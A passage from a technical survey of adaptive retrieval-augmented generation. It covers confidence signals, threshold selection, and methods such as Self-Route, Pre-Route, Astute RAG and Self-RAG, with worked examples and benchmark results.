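| Agreement | Share of N sampled answers that match the direct answer | Text only, but N extra runs |
| Stated confidence | The rating the model writes when asked | Text only |
| Probe | σ(w · h + b) | Internal states and labelled examples |

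Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as probability spreads over more tokens. High entropy means low confidence, so the system retrieves when entropy is above the threshold. It uses whole-answer uncertainty in the same way. Dividing by T keeps a long answer from looking uncertain merely because it has more tokens. The system can also score a long answer by the mean or maximum of the entropies at each token.

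To measure agreement, She and colleagues sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model vary its wording and choices. Exact matching would treat "UK" and "United Kingdom" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, a related measure, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups.

A probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the network as input. In the formula, h is the list of numbers that one layer produces, w and b are learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models questions with five retrieved documents each, then trained a probe on each model to tell whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory.

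The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 36% for a classifier given only the words of the prompt. States from the middle layers usually worked best. Huq and colleagues had replaced the names in the documents with invented ones, so the test measures what the models' states encoded about the documents rather than what the models had learned in training. A probe for direct answers has the same form but uses the states from before retrieval.

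### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives Canberra a probability of 0.55, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.10. (This invented example treats each city as one token.) The direct answer is Canberra, and the two token signals are

margin = 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20

entropy = −(0.55 ln 0.55 + 0.35 ln 0.35 + 0.10 ln 0.10) = 0.93

The system then samples five more answers and gets Canberra three times and Sydney twice, so agreement is 0.60. The table shows what the algorithm does at a lenient and a strict threshold for each signal.

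| Signal | Value | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.10: keep the answer | 0.30: retrieve |
| Entropy | 0.93 | 1.00: keep the answer | 0.50: retrieve |
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.50: keep the answer | 0.80: retrieve |

A threshold chosen for one signal doesn't carry over to another. With a threshold of 0.5, a system using agreement would keep the answer Canberra, while one using margin would retrieve. Agreement also varies by chance when there are few samples. If each sample has a 55% chance of being Canberra, five samples will include Canberra two or fewer times in about 41% of cases, so the same system could keep the answer one time and retrieve the next.

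### Methods from 2023 and 2024

Four earlier methods use these signals in more elaborate ways. FLARE checks confidence while the model is still writing. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the model drafts its next sentence, and the system searches if any token in the draft has a probability below the threshold. The system builds the search query from the draft, and the model then rewrites the sentence. For example, if asked when Radiohead's singer was born, the model might draft "Thom Yorke was born in 1966" with a low probability on the year. The draft makes a better query than the original question because it includes the singer's name.

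The other three appear in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 35 methods. DRAGIN also uses token probabilities, but it ignores common words such as "the", which can have a low probability just because another wording would do. It builds the query using attention weights, which reflect how much the model draws on each earlier word. Rowen compares answers in English and Chinese, or answers from different models, and retrieves when they disagree too much; a hybrid version makes both comparisons. SeaKR estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states and, after searching, picks the passage that lowers it.

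These checks use a lot of computation. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, FLARE ran the model 3.1 times per question, DRAGIN 4.5 times, SeaKR 14.6 times and Rowen between 29.5 and 55 times. Methods that only scored the direct answer needed fewer than two runs.

### Decide Then Retrieve

*Decide Then Retrieve*, from January 2026, goes back to a single threshold on the direct answer and changes the search instead. It needs no training. Its starting point is that retrieval is worthwhile when

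P_ret × P_gen > P_param

Here P_param is the chance that the direct answer is right, P_ret is the chance that the search finds the right passages, and P_gen is the chance that the model answers correctly from them. This is the earlier break-even condition, simplified by assuming that a model never answers correctly from the wrong passages.

In practice, the method makes no estimate of the left-hand side. It computes the whole-answer uncertainty, u, and retrieves when u exceeds a threshold. The paper tries thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, all of which demand great confidence. A value of 0.001 corresponds to an average token probability of 99.9%, and 0.01 to 99.0%. (The average is a geometric mean.)

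When u is too high, the model writes a short passage that answers the question. The system then searches once with the question and once with the passage, and takes five documents from each search. Searching with the passage can help when a short question has few words in common with the right document. The passage may contain false statements, so the method doesn't merge it with the question into a single query.

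The system scores each document by its similarity to the question, s₁, and to the passage, s₂. Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the two angles added together:

score = s₁ × s₂ − √(1 − s₁²) × √(1 − s₂²)

The three highest-scoring documents go into the prompt. When two documents have the same total similarity, the formula gives a higher score to the one with the more uneven match, although the paper presents it as a way to reward documents that match both the question and the passage. For example, a document with similarities of 0.95 and 0.65 scores 0.38, while one with 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.28.

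The next table separates the effect of the threshold from that of the new search. It gives average exact match on HotpotQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and WebQuestions, with a threshold of 0.001.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 22.83% | 31.87% |
| Always retrieve, ordinary search | 35.81% | 38.83% |
| Threshold, ordinary search | 35.98% | 39.58% |
| Always retrieve, two-path search | 37.84% | 39.84% |
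| Threshold, two-path search (full method) | 37.87% | 40.27% |

For the smaller model, nearly all of the gain comes from the better search. The threshold skipped only 7.6% of searches and added 0.03 points to the two-path search's score. It helped the larger model more, because that model had more right answers that retrieval could turn wrong. The clearest gain was on TriviaQA, where the 72-billion-parameter model with a threshold of 0.01 retrieved for 54.4% of questions and scored 67.2%, compared with 64.6% when it used the two-path search every time.

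Asking a model directly whether it needed outside information worked badly. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes for only 0.1% of questions, so its accuracy was almost the same as with no retrieval.

For most questions, the full method requires a direct answer, a generated passage, two searches and a second answer, so it does not save computation.

### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer needs questions with known answers and must run each one with and without documents. Suppose 400 such questions give these invented results:

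| Confidence in the direct answer | Questions | Right without documents | Right with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 65 | 62 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The model answers 220 questions correctly if it never retrieves and 247 if it always does. It answers 250 correctly with a threshold of 0.4, 260 with 0.6 and 257 with 0.8. The best choice is 0.6, where documents stop helping.

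The 260 is probably too optimistic, because the developer picked the threshold that did best on these same questions. The developer chose between 0.6 and 0.8 based on a difference of three questions, which could be due to chance. A fair estimate requires testing the chosen threshold on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, split about 2,000 questions into five parts. They tried 41 thresholds on four parts, applied the best one unchanged to the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They averaged the results over 20 such splits. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with a Wikipedia search, choosing a threshold on 120 questions overstated accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 0.5 points when using 960 questions. Adding a second threshold, to choose between one passage and five, raised these overstatements to 3.4 and 0.9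 points without making the policy significantly more accurate.

The second threshold achieved little because confidence in the direct answer is a poor predictor of how many passages to read. Dong and colleagues measured how well low confidence separated improvements from losses among the questions whose result changed when they added passages. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 for going from no passage to one, depending on the model and question set. It was 0.44 to 0.58 for going from one passage to five, which is close to guessing.

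The best threshold also depends on the search. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same TriviaQA questions with two sources of documents and allowed an average of at most two passages per question. The best policy skipped retrieval for 19% of questions when each came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, and for 61% when the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The model's direct answers and confidence were identical in both cases, but giving it five passages hurt its answers to 3.7% of questions with the pools and 13.2% with Wikipedia. A developer who changes the search should therefore choose the threshold again.

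Rescaling the confidence scores to match real accuracy does not improve a threshold chosen this way. If the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, the same questions fall above the new threshold as the old one. Dong and colleagues confirmed this in all 50 cases they checked. But accurate probabilities matter if the system compares them with a fixed penalty for retrieving.

*AB-RAG* (2026) shows why a developer should also test the signal itself. The method uses the model's certainty, the match between answer and evidence, and the spread of the retrieval scores to decide whether to stop or retrieve more within a fixed budget. One of its confidence signals was unsuitable for short answers, and a retrieval signal pointed in the opposite direction from the one expected.

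The first answer also takes time. Dong and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds for a direct answer on TriviaQA, 132 with one Wikipedia passage and 201 with five. A router that skips a share x of searches saves time only if

x > time for a direct answer / time for retrieving and answering

That is 81% (107/132) of the figure for always reading one passage and 53% (107/201) of the figure for always reading five. The policy that skipped 61% was therefore faster than always reading five passages but slower than always reading one.

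### Stated confidence in commercial models

Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to rate their own confidence from 0 to 1. The system retrieved documents when the rating fell below a threshold. On separate development questions, the best threshold was 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so the system skipped retrieval for those two only when they gave a rating of 1.0.

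Such high thresholds make sense because the confidence ratings were far too high. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers were exact matches. The strictness of exact match is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A developer who trusted the ratings and set the threshold at 0.5 would probably have retrieved far too rarely.

The router's F1 averaged 48.3% across the three models and six question sets, compared with 46.7% for always retrieving and 40.1% for never retrieving. It fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28.2% more tokens, because of the extra first answers.

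Part of the gain over always retrieving probably does not come from skipping searches. GPT-5.5 retrieved for about 98.5% of questions and still gained 1.6 points, the same as the average for all three models. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 1.5 points higher than in the always-retrieve condition, even though it retrieved for every question in both. Differences between runs, or between the two prompting procedures, may explain this.

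### Limiting the error rate

A threshold that gives the best average accuracy does not limit how often the system is wrong. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a second threshold and the option not to answer. The system returns the direct answer if that answer's uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and generates a new answer, which it returns only if the new answer's uncertainty is below the second threshold. If neither answer qualifies, the system does not answer.

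The developer sets a target α, the highest acceptable error rate among the questions the system answers. For each pair of thresholds, the method counts the answers given, M, and the wrong answers among them, K, on a set of calibration questions. It then computes how likely K or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were α:

p = P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K)

Suppose α is 15% and a pair of thresholds gives 200 answers, 20 of them wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, we would expect 30 errors, and the chance of 20 or fewer would be about 3%. This is fairly strong evidence that the pair meets the target.

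With many pairs to test, some will pass by luck. The method therefore divides a total allowance for false passes, δ, among the pairs. It starts from a promising pair found on a separate portion of the data. When a pair passes, its allowance moves to neighbouring pairs with looser thresholds. From the pairs that pass, the method selects the one that lets the model answer the most questions. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among answered questions is no higher than α.

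With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and a target error rate of 15%, the system answered 59% of questions directly and 40% after retrieval, leaving almost none unanswered. Its error rate was 14.0%. It averaged 2,727 correct answers, compared with 2,652 for a system that always retrieved and used one threshold to decide whether to answer. When Jia and colleagues also limited retrieval to 20% of questions, the first system's average fell only to 2,599.

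The advantage did not extend to SQuAD or Natural Questions, where always retrieving gave at least as many right answers at every target in the main results for two Llama models. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the calibration questions, and only for the chosen definition of a right answer, which by default was a similarity score of at least 0.7. The reported savings leave out the computation needed to measure uncertainty, which is substantial for a method that samples several answers.

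### Predicting the gain from retrieval

Confidence in the direct answer estimates only p₀, so another approach is to train a model to predict how much documents will improve the answer. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, define the gain as

gain = log (quality with documents / quality without documents)

A tiny constant added to both quality scores prevents division by zero. The predictors were trained on 24,000 questions from each of three sets and tested on 3,600 others. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gain, averaged over the 12 combinations of two models, two retrievers and three question sets. These correlations use the quality measure based on whether the reference answer implies the model's answer.

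| What the predictor uses | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| How rare the question's words are in the collection | 0.02 |
| Drop in the model's uncertainty after reading the documents | 0.27 |
| Question and documents | 0.36 |
| Internal states with and without documents | 0.47 |
| Question, documents and direct answer | 0.51 |
| Question, documents and both answers | 0.57 |

Only the first two predictors work without training. The first is a standard search statistic, so its failure does not show that a trained classifier such as Adaptive-RAG's would fail too.

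The predictor based on internal states avoids generating two answers but still requires a search for every question. The model processes the question once alone and once with the retrieved documents. Small trained additions to the network predict the quality of each answer before the model generates either one, and the predicted gain is the log of the ratio of the two predictions. Dado and colleagues found that choosing question by question with their predictors gave better answers than retrieving every time.

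### Where the signal fails

If the model is confident in a wrong answer, the system keeps it and skips the search that might have corrected it. Sampling more answers does not help if the model repeats the same mistake, as She and colleagues found on specialist medical questions, where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Requiring more confidence before skipping retrieval catches more of these errors, but the system then also retrieves documents for more questions the model had already answered correctly.

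A model can also be unsure about a question that documents do not help it answer. Searching then wastes time and may replace one wrong answer with another. GPT-3 often had this problem on PopQA, where the search tended to fail on the same questions as the model. In tests by Sah and colleagues, low stated confidence predicted improvement from retrieval with an AUROC of only 0.63.

Retrieval can turn a right answer wrong when the model is correct but unsure. If GPT-3.5 had answered "Google" to the logo question with confidence just below the threshold, the system would have fetched the text about Microsoft and returned the wrong company. ClashEval showed that right answers with low confidence are the easiest to displace, and those are the ones for which the algorithm retrieves documents.

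No threshold can avoid all of these errors. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with the Wikipedia search, low confidence separated helped from hurt questions with an AUROC of 0.74. This means that in about a quarter of the pairs of one helped and one hurt question, the model was more confident in its wrong answer to the helped question than in its right answer to the hurt one. In those pairs, any threshold that triggers retrieval for the helped question also triggers it for the hurt one.

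The system already has the direct answer when it retrieves documents, but the basic algorithm discards that answer without checking whether the documents support a different one.

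## Retrieving first, then deciding what to trust: Self-Route and answer comparison

After retrieving passages, a system can check whether they contain enough to answer the question and whether they change the answer the model gives without them. Self-Route makes only the first check, which detects missing evidence but often misses misleading evidence.

### How Self-Route works

Self-Route comes from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan. The method answers questions about long documents, such as novels, research papers and bundles of Wikipedia articles. Many models can now read such a document whole, but most providers charge by the token, so Self-Route tries a short extract first.

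Self-Route splits the document into chunks of 300 words and shows the model the five most similar to the question. The model gets the full text only if it replies "unanswerable", so each question takes one or two calls. The method relies on the model often giving the same answer from the chunks as from the full text. In the paper's tests, the two answers were identical for 63% of questions, though some of these answers were wrong.

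The table shows average scores on nine question sets. Each set uses F1, accuracy or ROUGE, which measures word overlap for summaries.

| Model | Full text | Five chunks (RAG) | Self-Route | Questions answered from chunks | Tokens used by Self-Route, relative to full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.67 | 32.60 | 48.89 | 57% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.70 | 37.33 | 46.41 | 77% | 38% |
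| GPT-3.5 | 32.07 | 30.33 | 35.32 | 74% | 39% |

These averages come from the paper's main table, where the gap between full text and RAG is 16.1 points for GPT-4o and 12.4 for Gemini. The body of the paper reports smaller gaps of 13.1 and 7.6 points. Those figures leave out the two datasets with the longest documents, which are novels averaging more than 140,000 words.

GPT-4o did as well with Self-Route as with the full text and used 61% of the tokens. Gemini saved more tokens but lost 3.3 points, and nearly half of that loss came from the two sets of novels. Gemini more often treated the retrieved chunks as enough to answer from, so it used the full text for fewer questions than GPT-4o did.

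Retrieving five chunks also used the fewest tokens for Gemini on the other seven sets. With one chunk, the first call was shorter but more questions needed the full text. With 50 chunks, Self-Route used 3% more tokens than reading the full text every time.

### What the check misses

A model can judge a question answerable from the chunks and still answer it wrongly. On the set of novels with multiple-choice questions, Gemini judged 62.5% of the questions answerable but got only 51.1% right with RAG. If the RAG score counts "unanswerable" as a wrong answer, Gemini judged at least 11% of the questions answerable and then got them wrong. By the same calculation, the figure for GPT-3.5 is at least 52%, since it judged 95.6% answerable and got 43.7% right. Multiple choice makes the problem worse, because a model can always pick one of the four options.

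Self-Route accepts some wrong answers because the retrieved text is misleading. Given the text about Microsoft from the logo question, the model has no obvious reason to write "unanswerable", so Self-Route returns "Microsoft" after one call without using the full text. A false passage that clearly states an answer has the same effect.

Self-Route also never falls back on the model's parametric knowledge. The prompts told the models to answer "based only on the provided passage", because the researchers wanted to test how well the models read, not what they remembered. That instruction lowered Gemini's full-text average on the seven shorter sets from 50.57 to 45.53, and its MuSiQue score from 54.56 to 40.22. Gemini may have memorised some of the lost answers from published copies of the question sets, but they would still have been correct answers for a user.

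In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Self-Route that answers from memory, instead of reading the full text, when the model finds the passages insufficient. The test used about 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and the biomedical set BioASQ, each with ten passages from Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly without passages, 55.5% with them and 58.1% with the modified Self-Route.

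Their data also show how much a better router could have gained. On 19.2% of the questions, Claude was right either with the passages or without them, but not both. The direct answer was the right one in 47.4% of these conflicts, so

hurt = 19.2% × 0.474 = 9.1%

helped = 19.2% × 0.526 = 10.1%

An oracle router would have scored 64.6% (55.5 + 9.1). The modified Self-Route gained 2.6 of those 9.1 points. It probably missed most of the other 6.5 because Claude also judged the passages that misled it to be sufficient.

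### Sending a better selection of text

Self-Route gives the model either five chunks or the full text, and two later methods were designed as something in between. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024) propose the first, order-preserving RAG, in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*. RAG systems usually put the most similar chunk first. Order-preserving RAG selects the same chunks but arranges them as they appear in the document, so a novel's events stay in sequence. This requires no extra model calls.

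The order of the chunks made little difference when there were eight, each 128 tokens long, but a large difference when there were many. With 128 chunks from each novel, Llama 3.1 70B scored an F1 of 38.4 in the usual order and 44.4 in the original order. Adding chunks improved the answers at first, then made them worse because the later chunks brought in more distracting text. Llama 3.1 70B did best with 32,000 to 48,000 tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model did best with 16,000.

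With 48,000 tokens, the larger Llama scored 47.3, compared with 34.3 when it read as much of the novel as it could. Part of that gap probably comes from truncation, because retrieval could draw on chapters that the full-text method had cut off. Llama's limit is 128,000 tokens and it read 117,000 on average, whereas Gemini read 196,000 for the same questions. Yu and colleagues also list Self-Route's scores of 35.0 with GPT-4o and 37.5 with Gemini, but these come from different answering models, so they do not show that reordering beats routing.

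Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, trained a small network called LDAR to choose how much text to send to the model. They started from the observation that passages can interfere with each other. A model sometimes answered correctly when given each of several passages alone, but wrongly when given all of them together. LDAR works in three steps.

1. A standard retriever scores the similarity of every passage to the question.
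2. LDAR reads the list of scores, but not the passages, and picks a lower and an upper cut-off in the ranking.
3. The answering model receives every passage between the two cut-offs.

The band can leave out the highest-ranked passages as well as the lowest. During training, LDAR receives a reward when the answering model gets the question right, so it learns a different policy for each model. An alternative that accepted or rejected each passage separately had too many combinations to explore, and it drifted towards sending every passage.

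Shim and colleagues compared the methods on LaRA, a benchmark of questions about novels, financial reports and research papers. The table gives average scores for five open models and four commercial ones, on documents of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. For RAG, the models received the top five passages after reranking.

| Models and document length | Full text | RAG | Self-Route | LDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
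| Open, 32,000 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 70.0 |
| Commercial, 32,000 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 |
| Open, 128,000 | 43.7 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
| Commercial, 128,000 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

LDAR scored highest in every row and used between 25% and 63% of the tokens in the full text. Self-Route did worse than plain RAG in three of the four rows. One reason is that a quarter of each average comes from questions the document does not answer, which the model should decline. When the model outputs "unanswerable", Self-Route gives it more text, and so more chances to find something that resembles an answer. On these questions, commercial models with the longer documents scored 57.5 with Self-Route and 74.1 with RAG. On the other three types of question, Self-Route beat RAG by about 3 points for those models but trailed by about 2 for open models.

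These unanswerable questions were a problem for LDAR too. When Shim and colleagues trained it on them, it learned to retrieve either nothing or irrelevant passages, so that the answering model would refuse. After they removed those questions from the training data, LDAR scored below RAG on them in all four rows. Training LDAR also requires questions with known answers and many runs of the answering model. LDAR cannot detect a false passage, because its input doesn't include the passages' text.

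### Pre-Route: choosing before the search

Self-Route always runs a search and a first reading, even when the question clearly needs the whole document. Pre-Route, the router in *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, May 2026), decides before searching whether to use the whole document. It receives the question; the document's title, type, length and opening lines; and a description of the answering model and search settings.

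The prompt takes the router through six considerations:

- what kind of question and document these are
- whether the evidence is likely to be in one place or scattered
- whether the document fits into the model's context window
- whether a search for names or dates would find the answer
- how well the answering model copes with long texts
- which option would cost less

The router then chooses RAG or full text, defaulting to RAG when they seem equally good. A large language model can do this without being trained for the task. Chen and colleagues also trained a router with 1.7 billion parameters on the written reasoning of larger models, using only cases where the larger model had chosen the better option.

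They tested both kinds of router on LaRA, with answers graded from 1 to 4. The table shows results for the small trained router with two answering models, and how often each strategy used the full text.

| Strategy | Qwen3-235B: score | Full text used | DeepSeek-R1: score | Full text used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 3.33 | 0% | 3.38 | 0% |
| Always full text | 3.51 | 100% | 3.44 | 100% |
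| Self-Route | 3.34 | 33.9% | 3.36 | 31.4% |
| Pre-Route | 3.43 | 22.7% | 3.51 | 20.6% |

With Qwen3-235B, Self-Route read a third of the documents in full and scored 0.01 higher than always using RAG. It scored lower than always using RAG in seven of the 12 combinations of answering model and setting that the researchers tried. The wording of its prompt may partly explain this, because the prompt instructed the model to give only the answer, while complete answers earned higher grades.

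But Self-Route also made poor choices. With DeepSeek-R1, it picked the better option for 52% of questions, compared with 73% for Pre-Route. Always choosing RAG would have been right for 65%, because ties count in favour of RAG. One question asked when darkness fell on April 2. The chunks gave the time as five minutes before seven, but the model wrote "unanswerable". Another asked whether a paper discussed a technique for language tasks. The chunks showed that it did not, and the model treated this "no" as a failure to find the answer.

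Chen and colleagues put the cost of a routing decision at $0.00076 for Self-Route and $0.00016 for the small Pre-Route model. The comparison is not quite fair, because Self-Route's figure already includes the answer whenever the model accepts the chunks. A rough estimate of the total takes $0.00076 as the price of any answer from chunks and uses the paper's price of $0.028 for reading 100,000 tokens. With Qwen3-235B, the average cost per question is then

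Self-Route: 0.00076 + 0.339 × 0.028 = $0.0103

Pre-Route: 0.00016 + 0.773 × 0.00076 + 0.227 × 0.028 = $0.0071

Pre-Route is about 30% cheaper, almost entirely because it reads fewer documents in full.

Pre-Route's advantage in quality did not carry over fully to LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions. There, Qwen3-235B answered 50% of questions correctly with Self-Route and 48% with Pre-Route, with DeepSeek-R1 as the router. Self-Route used the full text for 47% of questions and Pre-Route for 24%.

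Pre-Route makes its choice too early to detect a failed search. Like Self-Route, it has no option to answer from memory, so it cannot keep the model's correct answer when the document would change it to a wrong one.

### Keeping the more probable answer

To recover such an answer, a system needs to generate it and compare it with the answer from the documents. Wu and colleagues tested a simple way to do this in ClashEval, their set of questions paired with correct and altered documents. The model answers once without the document and once with it. The system averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of each answer, then returns the answer with the higher average.

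This raw comparison favours the document too much. A model that has just read an answer usually repeats it with high probability, whether or not it is true, while the probabilities of direct answers vary widely. Wu and colleagues therefore converted each probability to a percentile among answers of the same kind, direct or document-based. The system then chooses the answer with the higher percentile.

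The table shows accuracy on cases where either the direct answer or the document was right.

| Model | Always use the document | Higher raw probability | Higher percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% |

The percentile rule did much better than random replacement. Wu and colleagues randomly replaced GPT-4o's answers with its direct answers until it wrongly kept its own answer as often as under the rule, and accuracy was only 57.5%.

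The rule has a cost when the document is right. GPT-4o adopted a false document's answer in about 61% of cases without the rule and 21% with it. But when its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it kept the wrong answer in 17% of cases, up from about 4%. (As before, these rates are double the published ones.) If the direct answer is the right one in a share m of conflicts, the gain and loss balance when

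39.4 × m = 12.8 × (1 − m)

This gives m = 0.25. At these rates, the rule lowers GPT-4o's accuracy if the documents are right in more than three-quarters of conflicts, as they may be in a well-maintained collection. In the Google Search test by Wang and colleagues, the direct answer was right in 47.4% of conflicts. That would favour the rule, but the figure is for Claude, not GPT-4o.

The rule requires one extra call to get the direct answer. It also needs token probabilities and a stored sample of earlier answers to compute the percentiles.

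### One conflict, two checks

The logo question shows how the two kinds of check differ. Suppose the model answers Google without retrieved passages, with an average token probability of 0.70. When the prompt includes the passages about Microsoft, it answers Microsoft, with an average of 0.88. Both numbers are invented.

Self-Route asks the model only whether the passages answer the question. If the model accepts them with probability 0.95, the system answers "Microsoft" 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the model reads the full articles, which may also be about Microsoft.

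The raw comparison returns Microsoft too, since 0.88 is higher than 0.70. But suppose that 80% of the model's earlier direct answers had a probability below 0.70, while only 30% of its earlier answers with documents had one below 0.88. Then 0.70 is high for a direct answer from this model and 0.88 is low for an answer with documents. The percentile rule compares 80 with 30 and returns Google.

The first row of the next table is this case. The others change the facts.

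| Situation | Direct answer | Answer with passages | Self-Route | Percentile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passages concern the wrong company | Google, 80th percentile | Microsoft, 30th | Microsoft (wrong) | Google (right) |
| The passages report a change of leader after training ended | Former leader, 80th | Current leader, 30th | Current leader (right) | Former leader (wrong) |
| The passages lack the answer, but the full document has it | A wrong guess, 20th | Another wrong guess, 10th | Answer from the full document (right) | The first guess (wrong) |

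The first two rows have identical percentiles, but the correct choice between the two answers differs, so no rule that uses only the percentiles can get both rows right. A system needs other evidence, such as the date of the passages or whether several independent sources agree. In the third row, both answers are wrong, so comparing them does not help and the system has to look for more text.

### Grading passages before use

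Corrective RAG, which Yan, Gu, Zhu and Ling proposed in 2024, checks the passages before the answering model reads them. A small trained model scores each passage for relevance to the question. If at least one passage scores high enough, the system keeps only the useful parts. If all of them score low, it searches the web instead. Otherwise, it combines the retrieved passages with web results. The grading takes one run of the small model per passage, but no extra call to the answering model.

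This goes further than Self-Route because it can remove an irrelevant passage and search outside the original collection. But a fluent false passage will probably still score well, just as it passed the relevance check in Lai and Huang's prompts. The probes that Huq and colleagues trained on models' internal states can also flag documents that contradict each other, but a single false document contradicts nothing else in the prompt.

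### Astute RAG: merging recalled and retrieved passages

Astute RAG, the main method of Wang and colleagues, adds the model's own knowledge to the evidence before the comparison.

1. The model writes down what it knows about the question as a short passage. The prompt asks for accuracy and lets the model write nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model sorts them into groups that agree with each other and sets the irrelevant ones aside.
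3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and selects one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) notes that the recalled passage is most useful when the retrieved documents are sparse, noisy or misleading. The system can repeat the sorting several times, but in their main tests Wang and colleagues did it once, in the same call as the final answer. Astute RAG therefore took two calls, one more than ordinary RAG, but used less than 5% more tokens because the ten retrieved passages already made up most of the prompt.

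One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. From memory, the model wrote that Zachary Levi plays the role in all the films. Four retrieved passages named Jason Lee, one supported Levi, and the other five were irrelevant. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and returned Lee, which is correct. The percentile rule would have used only two probabilities, whereas Astute RAG could consider that four sources agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when web pages copy from each other.

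The table compares accuracy on the questions with Google Search passages. The fourth column is the version of Self-Route that falls back on memory.

| Model | Direct answer | Ordinary RAG | Self-Route with memory | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
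| Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% |

With Claude, Astute RAG scored 6.2 points higher than ordinary RAG, about two-thirds of the 9.1 points an oracle router would gain. Astute RAG chose the right side in roughly 80% of conflicts, while always following the passages would have been right in 52.6%. It also correctly answered some questions that Claude got wrong both with and without passages, so not all of the gain came from choosing between two existing answers.

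Wang and colleagues also tested a worst case in which none of the five passages was helpful. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below Claude's direct answers, while Astute RAG scored close to them. Astute RAG also did not lose accuracy when most of the passages were good, unlike the five-step prompt that Chen, Qian and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of the improvement over ordinary RAG is possible without sorting the evidence. Sampling several answers and having the model choose the most consistent one raised Claude's score to 58.7% and Mistral Large's to 59.5%, but used about three times as many tokens. Removing the labels showing whether each passage came from memory or an external source lowered Gemini's score by only 0.6 points, so most of the benefit does not depend on them.

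The method also needs a model that can recall useful facts and follow a long instruction. With Mistral Nemo, the smallest of the four models, Astute RAG scored only 0.1 points higher than the version of Self-Route that falls back on memory.

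## Training or prompting a model to decide when to search

Most of the routers described so far are rules or classifiers outside the answering model. A developer can instead train the model to write the decision as part of its output, or give it a search tool and let it choose when to search.

### Self-RAG: markers for retrieving and judging

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to write special markers alongside their text.

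| What the marker records | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Whether to retrieve before the next sentence | Yes, no, or keep using the earlier passages |
| Whether a passage is relevant | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Whether the passage supports the sentence | Fully, partially or not at all |
| How useful the answer is | 1 to 5 |

Before each sentence, the model writes the first marker. If it chooses to retrieve, the system fetches several passages, and the model writes one candidate sentence from each, with its judgements. The system keeps the candidate that scores best on probability and judgements combined. A developer can also set how readily the system retrieves, using a threshold δ:

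P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system searched unless the model gave "no" at least four times the probability of "yes".

The researchers used GPT-4 to create the training labels, giving it an instruction and a response and asking whether web documents would help produce a better response. They collected 12,594 of these judgements and trained a second Llama 2 model, the critic, to imitate them. The critic's retrieval judgements matched GPT-4's 93.8% of the time. The critic then inserted markers into about 146,000 training examples.

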